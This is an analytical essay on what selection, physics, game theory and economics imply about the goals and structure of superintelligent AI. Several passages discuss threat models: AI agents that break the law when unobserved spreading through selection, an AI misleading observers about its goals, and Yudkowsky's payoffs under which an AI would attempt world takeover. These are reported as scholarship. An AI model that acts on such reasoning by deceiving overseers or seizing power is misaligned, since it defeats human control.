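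The prediction doesn't apply to an AI that is much more powerful than everyone else, because it has little reason to care how others treat it. Miller and colleagues therefore separated two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their argument counts against this version, because a smarter AI would understand game theory better and so might change its goals. In the weak version, for almost every such pair, there is at least one environment where the combination is possible. Their argument doesn't affect the weak version.

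### Which goals would spread?

The goals in a population of agents can also change without any single agent changing its own goals. If agents with one goal produce more successors than agents with another, that goal becomes more common. The dispute about AI is over how much this process would depend on what people want.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, or "retention"), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes. Web browsers, for example, differed in their features, each version built on the last, and users spread the ones they liked. Eventually, even Chrome's rivals imitated it.

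The Price equation describes how the average value $\bar z$ of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $w$ is how many successors an individual leaves and $\bar w$ is the average. The covariance in the first term measures how strongly the trait goes together with leaving more successors. The second term measures how far successors differ from their predecessors.

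Suppose half of all AI agents never break the law, the other half break it when they can avoid getting caught, and companies copy the lawbreakers 10 per cent more often. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero. The first term raises the lawbreakers' share from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one round of copying, and to more than 99 per cent after fifty rounds.

This resembles the future that Hendrycks feared. An agent that may break the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that must always obey it, so it will sometimes do better and never needs to do worse. He expected companies and armies to adopt agents that helped them beat their rivals, and to drop human checks to save money. He also expected AI generations to be very short, so selection that takes thousands of years in animals might take far less time. He concluded that the most influential AIs would probably be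 selfish, by which he meant behaving in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others.

Hendrycks's claim is about behaviour. As he noted, a lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't intend to increase its fitness. An AI might spread because it wants to, because more copies would help it get something else it wants, or because customers like it. So even if he was right, we might learn little from selection about its final goals.

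In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they thought it was closer to domestication. Wolves bred without human control and had to look after themselves, whereas people chose which dogs to breed, often for gentleness and obedience. Developers and customers choose AIs with even more foresight, so a ruthless market could still reward docile ones. Boudry and Friederich did agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" by reproducing on their own and competing without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry also objected that the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

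The comparison with dogs is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfishness. But breeders can select only for traits they can recognise, and Hendrycks pointed out that appearing useful can help a product spread. Unlike a dog, a superintelligence could study the tests used to select it. Breeders also don't always want gentle animals, and an army might select its AIs for much the same qualities that breeders want in a guard dog.

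### The frontier in space

Selection would have more effect if superintelligences spread between the stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used selection to predict what settlers would do without knowing what the first settlers wanted. He assumed that their values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that an empty star system belongs to whoever arrives first. After enough time, the settlers at the frontier would be those whose ancestors had moved fastest.

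To see what this requires, let $R$ be the resources a colony has available for ships, $C$ the cost of each ship, and $A$ the number it must launch for one to arrive. The number of new colonies it founds is

$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}$$

Suppose a colony can build 1,000 slow ships, of which one in 100 arrives, so it founds ten new colonies. Faster ships take five times the resources and only one in 200 arrives, so the same colony could build 200 and found one new colony. The fast settlers barely replace themselves, but they always reach the next empty stars first. As long as $G$ is above 1 at the front, some settlers can give up a little growth for a little more speed and pull ahead. This stops only when $G$ reaches 1, at which point an enormous number of ships set out and on average only one from each colony succeeds.

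The settlers at the front would therefore act as if they cared about little except having descendants there. Hanson calculated that few would remain far behind the front, and those who did would hurry to catch up. They would leave large amounts of resources unused because slow projects would delay them.

Hanson also quotes astronomers who used selection to predict the opposite. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful enough weapons, so only peaceful ones live long enough to settle much of the galaxy. Michael Papagiannis expected the survivors to be "stable, highly ethical and spiritual". These predictions differ because the astronomers considered what kills a civilisation at home, while Hanson considered what gets settlers to empty stars first. Both could be right, since a peaceful civilisation could survive its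 weapons and then, over thousands of generations, produce a few colonies that cared more about speed.

How much a trait spreads depends heavily on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short journeys, which take many generations, with long-range settlement, which takes few. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 generations in steps of ten light years, but only ten in steps of 10,000 light years. With the 10 per cent advantage from the earlier example, ten generations would raise a trait's share from 50 to only 72 per cent.

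Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how unrestricted selection could favour minds that gave up art, play and friendship if these gave no competitive advantage, and perhaps even minds that weren't conscious. The result could be a highly productive civilisation with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

### What could stop selection?

Selection among goals requires all three conditions, and exact copying would remove most of the variation. Computers can copy software without error and check each copy against the original, so a mind could in principle have billions of successors with the same goal. Selection could still favour one maker's AIs over another's, but exact copying would produce no new goals.

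Agents can also correct changes when they occur, which affects the second term of the Price equation. In the earlier example, suppose developers find 5 per cent of the new lawbreaking agents in each round and make them law-abiding. The lawbreakers' share then settles at 45 per cent instead of approaching 100 per cent. If the developers correct 10 per cent, the lawbreakers slowly disappear, because their 10 per cent advantage in copying no longer makes up for the corrections. An AI that protected its own final goal in its successors would counteract selection in the same way, whether the goal was good or bad.

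Central control could prevent some variants from spreading faster than others. Hanson (2003) argued on the Extropians list that without unified control over the universe, nobody can take over evolution in the long run. Robert Bradbury had suggested that advanced life would come to prefer staying hidden to spreading. Hanson replied that any beings who preferred more descendants would eventually outnumber the rest. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Hendrycks also accepted that unprecedented global coordination could stop natural selection among AIs.

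Even without central control, a civilisation could protect its goal by being patient. Suppose it spends 1 per cent of its resources in each generation on making its people happy, while a rival spends everything on expansion. After 100 generations it will be only 37 per cent as large as it would have been, and after 1,000 it will be tiny by comparison. But it could instead expand as fast as its rival and start spending on happiness only when there was nothing left to settle. Selection would then have favoured patience without favouring either final goal, provided that the civilisation still wanted happy people when the expansion ended.

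The track hypothesis and Hanson's forecast therefore disagree mainly about when lock-in happens. If it happens early, the makers' values (or their mistakes) could last indefinitely. If competition continues for many generations before anyone can protect their goals, what the makers wanted will matter much less.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Once a superintelligence exists, we could try to learn its goals by watching it. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices and call these *revealed preferences*. Miller and colleagues expected this method to work on AIs too. They thought that unless an AI acted at random, observers of similar intelligence would constantly learn something about its preferences.

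Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle the question. Behaviour depends both on what an agent wants and on how it turns its wants into actions. If $R$ is the agent's goal and $p$ is its *planner*, the rule that turns goals into behaviour, then an observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$:

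$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many different pairs of planner and goal produce the same behaviour. A chess player who always makes the worst possible move might want to lose and plan perfectly, or might want to win but always pick the move that serves that goal worst. The player might also want nothing and follow a fixed list that gives a move for every position. All three explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching more games won't show which is correct. We can construct three explanations like these for any behaviour.

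Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Any full explanation of an agent's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the three explanations above contain hardly anything else. The explanation we would normally accept for a human being has to describe their real values and their typical mistakes separately. It will probably be more complicated, so a preference for simplicity would lead us away from it.

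If we assume that a superintelligence plans almost perfectly, we can reject any explanation of its behaviour that makes it a terrible planner. We would have to justify that assumption with something other than its behaviour, such as an inspection of its code. Even then, more than one goal may fit what it does. Miller and colleagues noted that an AI might accept some losses to mislead its observers. Two patient civilisations could also send out the same ships at the same speeds for as long as there were empty stars to reach, even if one planned to fill the galaxy with happy people and the other with paperclips.

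## What do physics and information theory imply about how such minds would be built?

A mind that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips could not send signals faster than light, and both would have to get rid of the heat their computers produce. More intelligence would help them work around these limits but, if current physics is right, could not remove them. We may therefore be able to predict something about how a very large mind would be built without knowing what it wants.

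### Signal delay and the unity of a mind

Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth. A person would hardly notice the delay, but a processor running at one gigahertz completes about 42 million cycles in that time. A reply to a request sent to the far side takes at least 84 million cycles to arrive. Until then, the processor can either sit idle or continue with old information.

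In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999) worked out what this means for "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. He measured the problem with a ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{cycle time}}$$

$S$ is roughly the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. For a human brain it is about 1, since a nerve signal travelling at around 100 metres per second crosses the brain's roughly 10 centimetres in about a millisecond, which is also about how long a neuron's cycle takes. A system with an $S$ near 1 can keep all its parts up to date, but when $S$ is much higher, most of the information each part has about the others is out of date.

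A mind can therefore be large and closely unified only if it thinks slowly. Human minds act as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running in software at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. At a million times that speed, the limit would be 30 metres.

One of Sandberg's imaginary designs, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its switches operate in a trillionth of a second, which gives it an $S$ of about 40 billion, and only regions about 0.3 millimetres across can stay synchronized. It would also consist mostly of cable. If each processing node has about 100 links and one in a hundred is long, the links take up some 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, and the nodes would fit in a surface layer 1,350 metres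 thick.

Sandberg thought such a system could still be a single mind if it were organised in levels. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in to regulate them. A larger mind could have more levels, with the highest working very slowly. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he added that the outside world might move at a convenient pace for a fast civilisation organised this way, even though the world would seem frozen to its individual members.

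In a large, fast mind, signal delay prevents one centre from directing every action, so the parts must be able to act without waiting for instructions. But they could still share a goal, just as the offices of a shipping company can follow one plan without knowing what the others are doing at that moment. So we can't tell from delay alone whether there would be one controller or many.

### The cost of erasing a bit

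Heat sets another limit. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, has fallen by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall, so it must rise by at least as much somewhere else. If the computer does this by releasing heat into surroundings at temperature $T$, the heat must be at least

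$$E = kT \ln 2$$

This is *Landauer's limit*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills space, it is a hundredth of that.

The limit applies only to erasing information. If you add 3 and 4 and keep only the 7, you can't tell which numbers you started with. If you also keep the 3, you can recover the 4. A *reversible* computer never erases information as it calculates, so in principle it can calculate without using up energy. It can save its answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear its memory. But it must still erase information when it corrects errors, because that turns several possible wrong states into one right state. Sandberg also expected a mind to use up energy whenever it deals with the outside world, which it can't run backwards.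 A superintelligence could make this energy use very small but not eliminate it.

Slow computing also produces less heat. Sandberg's later post describes a sphere of tiny electronic switches that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. At full speed, the sphere would melt if its radius exceeded 470 metres. At about 3 per cent of that speed, each switch would give off a thousandth of the heat, so the radius could reach 470 kilometres and total computation would be about 30 million times greater. The regions that could stay synchronized would be about 32 times wider, but the sphere would be 1,000 times wider, so it would contain some 30,000 times as many of them. A mind that wanted as much computation as possible would have a reason to become huge, slow and loosely connected, while one that needed to decide quickly would have a reason to stay small.

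Designing around one physical limit can make another more restrictive. Sandberg calculated what size of shell of solar collectors around the Sun would erase the most bits per second. It would be so cold, and therefore so large, that sunlight would take 26 days to reach it. He judged this impractical because of the delays and the material it would need. He concluded that physics allows a great variety of designs, and that nobody can predict their exact uses because these depend on what the builders want.

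### Would advanced civilisations wait for the cold?

Sandberg later tried to derive behaviour from these limits. The *Fermi paradox* is the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilisations, although some would have had time to spread across the galaxy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that such civilisations might be *aestivating*, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season.

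The argument assumes that more computation helps with nearly any goal. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, and space is getting colder as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years its temperature will level off near $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin. A joule will then be enough to erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can now. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass, converted into energy at that time, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore collect matter, switch most of itself off and wait for the universe to cool.

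Sandberg and colleagues considered several reasons why a civilisation might not wait for the universe to cool before computing. Impatience need not be a problem, because a mind that can pause itself would not experience the wait. The civilisation would not wait for ever, because the cooling eventually stops. Stars would keep burning in the meantime, but a star loses less than 0.1 per cent of its mass by shining, so a civilisation that could turn matter into energy would lose little. It would have to stop its own members from starting early and leave machines to guard against newcomers. When it resumed activity, a message might take 326 million years to cross it. This delay would matter if its goals required all its parts to work together, but much less if each part could produce something valuable alone, such as happiness.

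In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson wrote that the hypothesis's physics was wrong. He had made the central objection in an email to Sandberg, *for the fermi paradox fans* (2014). Energy is conserved, so nobody uses it up. People use up the difference between an ordered state and a disordered one, such as a charged battery and a flat one.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel developed this objection in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They measured the scarce resource as *negentropy*, the gap between a system's entropy and its maximum possible entropy. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of space.

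Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine can use the flow of heat between them to clear a memory, putting the memory's entropy into the cold rock. This works until the rocks reach the same temperature, so the number of bits it can erase depends on how far the rocks started from equilibrium. None of this entropy has to go into the background radiation, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the background to cool. Sandberg and colleagues had implicitly assumed that all the entropy must go into the background.

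Waiting would help only once the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference within it. Then the only difference left would be between its matter and the colder background. For matter at temperature $T_R$ and a background at $T$, the number of bits it could erase is proportional to

$$\frac{T_R}{T} - 1 - \ln\frac{T_R}{T}$$

If the matter is ten times as hot as the background, this comes to 6.7. If the civilisation keeps the matter warm until the background is a hundred times colder, it comes to 992. So aestivation could make sense at the very end, but Bennett and colleagues argued that even this could be postponed. The civilisation could use a little spare matter to build an insulated box around some of the background radiation and use it as another cold rock. It could keep doing this as long as there was more matter to take. The cooling of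 space would then be an extra reason to take control of matter early, including cold, inert matter that seems useless.

Bennett and colleagues still gave a reason to compute slowly. Running a computation faster wastes more negentropy, a loss similar to friction, so a civilisation short of negentropy would choose a moderate pace, which is different from shutting down for a trillion years. They also warned that both arguments treat the background as an unlimited cold reservoir and could fail if it isn't.

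Both sides accepted Landauer's limit. They disagreed about where a civilisation could put its entropy, and one overlooked option changed the predicted motive from waiting to expanding. Deriving a motive from a physical limit requires a complete list of the agent's options, to show that it has no better way to deal with the limit. People are unlikely to have such a list for a mind far more capable than their own. The rebuttal is good evidence against waiting, but its case for expansion holds only for an agent whose goals can use that much matter.

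### Simple ideas that any mind might find

Scarcity may also affect how minds think. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in his 1985 essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that aliens would probably think enough like us for us to communicate with them. He expected them to use the same problem-solving methods as people, such as breaking a hard problem into subgoals, describing things by their parts, looking for causes, remembering similar cases and planning before filling in details. His reason was that they would also have limited resources and would need ways to represent objects, causes and goals.

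He added what he called the *sparseness principle*. Some ideas, such as those of arithmetic, are much simpler than any others that do the same job, so every evolving intelligence will eventually come across them. Suppose a species adds as we do, except that it thinks 17 and 5 make 23. Its rule takes longer to state because it needs an exception. It also works less well, since a trader who combines 17 jars with 5 will expect 23 but have only 22. Few rules similar to ordinary addition are useful, so a mind that needs to count jars will probably end up with ours.

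Minsky's argument assumes that a mind tries simple ideas first, as he thought evolution does, and stops when it finds one that is good enough. A superintelligence might keep searching and replace its early ideas with complicated ones that work slightly better. It might also share our ideas simply because it learned them from us. Even if Minsky was right, shared arithmetic would help us understand how a superintelligence keeps track of its resources, but not what it wants to use them for.

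In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that swirling patterns on a lifeless planet can be as computationally sophisticated as anything on Earth, and he takes literally the saying that the weather has a mind of its own. If he is right, complexity alone need not produce familiar thinking. This is a weaker objection to Minsky's view, because the weather doesn't have to solve problems or ration anything.

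### What an agent must know about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned a world model, whether or not its designers gave it one. A *world model* here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with some fixed probability. Before it makes 100 attempts, we let it choose between two goals, "the door opens more than 60 times" and "the door opens 60 times or fewer". A competent robot will choose the more likely one. We then offer the same choice with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches from "more" to "fewer" at about 70, it is acting as if the door opens 70 per cent of the time,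 even if that number isn't written anywhere in its code.

Let $P$ be the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the estimate extracted from the agent. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success always comes within a fraction $\delta$ of the best possible, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.01 when $n$ is 5,001. Even for an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the error is at most about 0.03 when $n$ is 5,001. So an agent can't achieve very long goals, even unreliably, without an accurate model. Its model of rare events can still be poor. If an event happens once in 10,000 times, the bound when $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 51 is about 0.002, or twenty times the event's probability,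 so the agent's model might leave the event out entirely.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but it makes strong assumptions about the environment. The number of states must be finite, the agent must see exactly which one it is in, and the probabilities must never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out permanent events such as death or extinction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such theorem holds for agents that pursue only immediate results, because such an agent could act perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities.

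*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models trained to simulate the settings in which AI agents work, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. This is fair if "need" means that the information must be present in some form, but the theorem doesn't imply that the agent runs a detailed simulation. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people use "world model" for many kinds of system, and a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose.

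The theorem is also hard to apply to a superintelligence because its proof involves giving the agent one goal after another and observing its behaviour, and a mind with a fixed final goal might refuse the goals we gave it. It would still need many instrumental goals, so it would probably need a good model of the world too, though the theorem doesn't prove this. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues avoided that problem because they already knew the agent's goal and inferred its world model from its behaviour. If a superintelligence could carry out many long plans that depended on people, we could expect it to be good at predicting how people usually react, whether or not it cared what happened to them.

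## Would power settle in one mind or stay with many?

Signal delay would force a planet-sized mind to let its parts act without waiting for instructions, but those parts could still serve one goal. Physics therefore doesn't determine whether there would be one ruler or many. The answer affects how much else we can predict, because game theory applies only when there are several agents. If a single agent controlled everything, outcomes would depend mostly on what it wanted.

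Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, set two tests for a singleton. It must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it must effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A superintelligent dictator or a democratic world republic could pass both tests. So could a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else, if it was detailed enough to steer the whole society. A singleton might contain millions of agents with goals of their own and do little except keep them safe. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

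Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thought it more likely true than not. One of his reasons was that people have organized into increasingly large groups, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now alliances that cover continents. But this trend has only a few steps, and it sometimes reverses. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

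Another reason was that a singleton could end costly conflicts. An authority would solve the problem of the two farmers who share a well by fining anyone who pumped hard. Bostrom's larger examples were arms races and the race between settlers that Hanson expected to waste the resources of space. The worse the losses from such conflicts become, the more reason the parties have to create an authority over themselves. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, though neither came close to being a singleton.

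The parties would also have to consider what happens if the authority turns out badly. Unlike a badly run state, a badly run singleton has no neighbours that might take in its people, give it an example to learn from or conquer it.

### A lead that compounds

A singleton could also form without anyone's agreement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's summary of his argument in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leading project in past technology races was usually between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how fast the projects are improving.

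Suppose two projects follow the same path, with capability doubling every $D$ weeks, and one is $t$ weeks ahead. The leader's capability is then larger than its rival's by a factor of

$$2^{t/D}$$

If capability doubles once a year, a 26-week lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every four weeks, the same lead makes the leader about 90 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. The rival would reach the leader's present level in six months, but the leader could use that time to stop the rival.

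Yudkowsky expected very fast growth because an AI that does AI research can use each improvement to find the next. He also thought most AIs would use a decisive advantage if they had one. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects their online argument from 2008, he gave illustrative payoffs of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If a failed takeover is worth 0, an expected utility maximiser with these payoffs should attempt one whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. An agent nearly satisfied with what it can get by trading would need much better odds. Bostrom thought a group of people would be more likely than a superintelligence to hold back from using a decisive advantage.

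Once in power, a singleton might use surveillance to stop any challenger from arising, and its goals could then become permanent through value lock-in.

### Can one project outgrow the world?

Hanson did not see how one project could get so far ahead. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. Of the people he knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. By 1968, Engelbart's team had demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and a working hypertext system. He wanted such tools to help the team build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

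In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that being intelligent means being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve intelligence. A project that sells its improvements helps its rivals, but keeping them secret means giving up money it could have spent on more research. He compared people who imagine a lone superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it by himself.

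In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would equal only about an eighth of the world's, which was about $80 trillion a year at the time. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

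But a project might not need to produce more than everyone else if it could take what others had produced. Joshua Fox, commenting on Grace's post, pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Another commenter replied that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with stealing theirs.

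Hanson accepted that some past innovations had left a single winner. All life on Earth seems to descend from one form, which eliminated any others. He thought farming and industry spread much more widely mainly because people could copy each other by then. Leads also shrink when competitors depend on each other for supplies or share technical standards, and grow when success depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky believed that AI did depend on such choices, and that a single discovery could let its finder take over, however much everyone had shared before. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily trade what they had learned, because each would store it in its own form.

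The evidence from the AI systems of the 2020s partly supports each of them. Rival companies use broadly similar designs and copy each other's ideas quickly, as Hanson expected. Training these systems is also very expensive, which makes it harder for a small, secret project to take the lead unexpectedly. But much of the systems' ability comes from training a general design on huge amounts of raw text, and in 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

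### Where an organisation stops growing

An organisation may also stay small because further growth isn't profitable. The economist Ronald Coase explained why in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He asked why firms exist at all, since a publisher, for example, could hire an editor, a printer and an accountant afresh for every book. He answered that using a market has costs, because you have to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. Inside a firm, a manager can tell an employee what to do instead.

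Managing has costs too, and Coase expected them to rise as a firm grows, because managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. So a firm will keep taking on tasks until the next one would cost as much to organise inside as to buy outside. Suppose buying a task costs $t$ dollars on top of the work itself, and organising the firm's $n$th task costs $kn$ dollars. The firm stops growing at

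$$n^* = \frac{t}{k}$$

If $t$ is 10 dollars and $k$ is 10 cents, the firm does 100 tasks itself and buys the rest. Better management that halves $k$ lets it grow to 200 tasks, but if better contracts also halve $t$, it shrinks back to 100. AI could easily lower both costs, since a system that can supervise a huge office can also negotiate quickly with a thousand suppliers. So we can't infer that organisations will grow just because AI makes them easier to run. For one firm to absorb the whole economy, its internal costs would have to stay below the market's costs at every size.

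Coase's model also assumes that somebody enforces contracts and stops firms from robbing each other. If superintelligences had no such authority over them, an organisation could grow by conquest even after buying from others had become cheaper than doing the work itself.

### Workers who are copies

Management is costly partly because workers have their own aims and may slack, hide mistakes or take trade secrets to a competitor. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked what would happen if the workers were ems copied from the same person. He used *superorganism* to mean a group of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

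A superorganism would test an em's loyalty in staged situations and save its state when it was rested and focused. It would make a copy from that saved state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Every copy would work at its best, which Shulman thought might raise productivity severalfold, and none would exist long enough for its values to drift. The superorganism could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the most successful and delete the others.

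Copying a person does not guarantee shared goals. Two copies of a selfish person have the same psychology, but each wants a different individual to survive. Shulman pointed out that some people already hold views that would suit them to sharing goals with their copies. They might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Even a brain emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other.

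In Coase's terms, shared goals reduce $k$, but they may not stop internal costs from rising. Suppose 60 per cent of these costs come from conflicting aims and the rest from managers knowing too little about each task. Perfect loyalty would lower $k$ from 10 cents to 4, and the firm would grow from 100 tasks to 250. It would stop there because even a loyal worker can make the wrong part when their information is out of date.

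Hanson reached a similar conclusion in *Shulman On Superorgs*, another post on Overcoming Bias. He thought Shulman had shown at most that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours. Families and firms share values much better than nations do, which suggests that sharing values gets harder with scale. In a large mind, values may also be hard to separate from the rest of what it has learned, so parts that adapt to different work may come to want different things. Hanson also thought ems could get most of the gains of shared values from ordinary property rights and contracts. They would need these anyway to protect themselves from copies of other ems, and using them among copies of the same em would take little extra effort.

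His best objection was that copies with different experiences, such as a year in a hospital and a year in a shipyard, will learn different things that may be impossible to combine in one mind. Deleting both copies would keep their values from drifting but lose what they learned, while keeping them would leave the superorganism with specialists whose values may diverge. An AI would largely avoid this problem if it could save new skills in a form its copies could load. Yudkowsky's doubts about trade between different designs would then favour the superorganism, because its members could exchange skills that they couldn't easily buy from outsiders.

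Hanson's evidence from families and nations is less persuasive, because no family or nation has ever consisted of exact copies that its leaders could test and reset.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but losing 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat the losses like its daily deletions and replace the lost members later.

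Alternatively, superorganisms that didn't trust each other could agree to a treaty with inspections. Each would contribute copies to joint teams, which could search every member's territory and report any violations. The inspectors' messages would be short and public, to make it hard to send coded information, and the inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state so they couldn't carry home military secrets. Shulman thought this arrangement could grow into a singleton if every power joined.

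### Merging by adding up utilities

Agents with different goals might avoid the need for inspectors by becoming one agent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested in 2019 that AIs could do this by combining their utility functions. For two agents, the merged agent would score each outcome $o$ by a weighted sum:

$$W(o) = w\,u_1(o) + (1-w)\,u_2(o)$$

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that never goes against a preference all its members share. He proved that if each member's choices and the group's own choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the group must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

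For example, one AI might want to cover a mountain range with telescopes while another wants to cover it with forest. Each values getting all the land at 1 and none at 0. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but the war ruins 40 per cent of the land, so each expects 0.3. If they put telescopes on the peaks and trees on the slopes, the first gets 0.8 and the second 0.7. If they merge into one agent that weights their values equally, it scores war at 0.3, giving everything to one side at 0.5, and the mixed plan at 0.75. It therefore chooses the mixed plan, which both AIs prefer to war.

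But a weighted sum doesn't guarantee that each side gets a share. Suppose two AIs want the same 100 identical planets for different purposes, and each values them in proportion to how many it gets. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides them. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it uses all 100 for the first AI's purpose. The AIs would therefore want to bargain over the division as well as the weights.

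Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members agree on how likely each outcome is. Suppose two AIs share 100 units of energy equally. One thinks a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of staying calm, and the other thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of flaring. Both would like to bet everything on this, because each expects to get 90 units instead of 50. But a merged agent that averages their beliefs gives each result a 50 per cent chance. It expects each side to get 50 units whether or not it bets, so it has no reason to bet. Both AIs could therefore expect to do worse by merging.

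Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that a joint agent that captures all such gains must give more weight over time to whichever party predicts better. In effect, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happened. If the star stays calm, equal weights become nine to one. Smaller disagreements add up too. If one AI gives 60 per cent to what happens in each of ten tests and the other gives 40 per cent, the first ends up with about 58 times the weight of the second. So a merger of equals could gradually become rule by one party's goals, and the losing party would have agreed to this because it expected to be right.

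If two AIs merged and one began to lose influence, any part of it that still existed separately would want to leave. Each AI would therefore need to be sure that the other had handed over its resources and had not hidden a way to restore its old goals.

### Leads and alliances among existing AIs

Nobody can test these theories on superintelligences yet, but existing AI systems provide some evidence about leads and coordination. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index, and the lead on this index has changed hands often.

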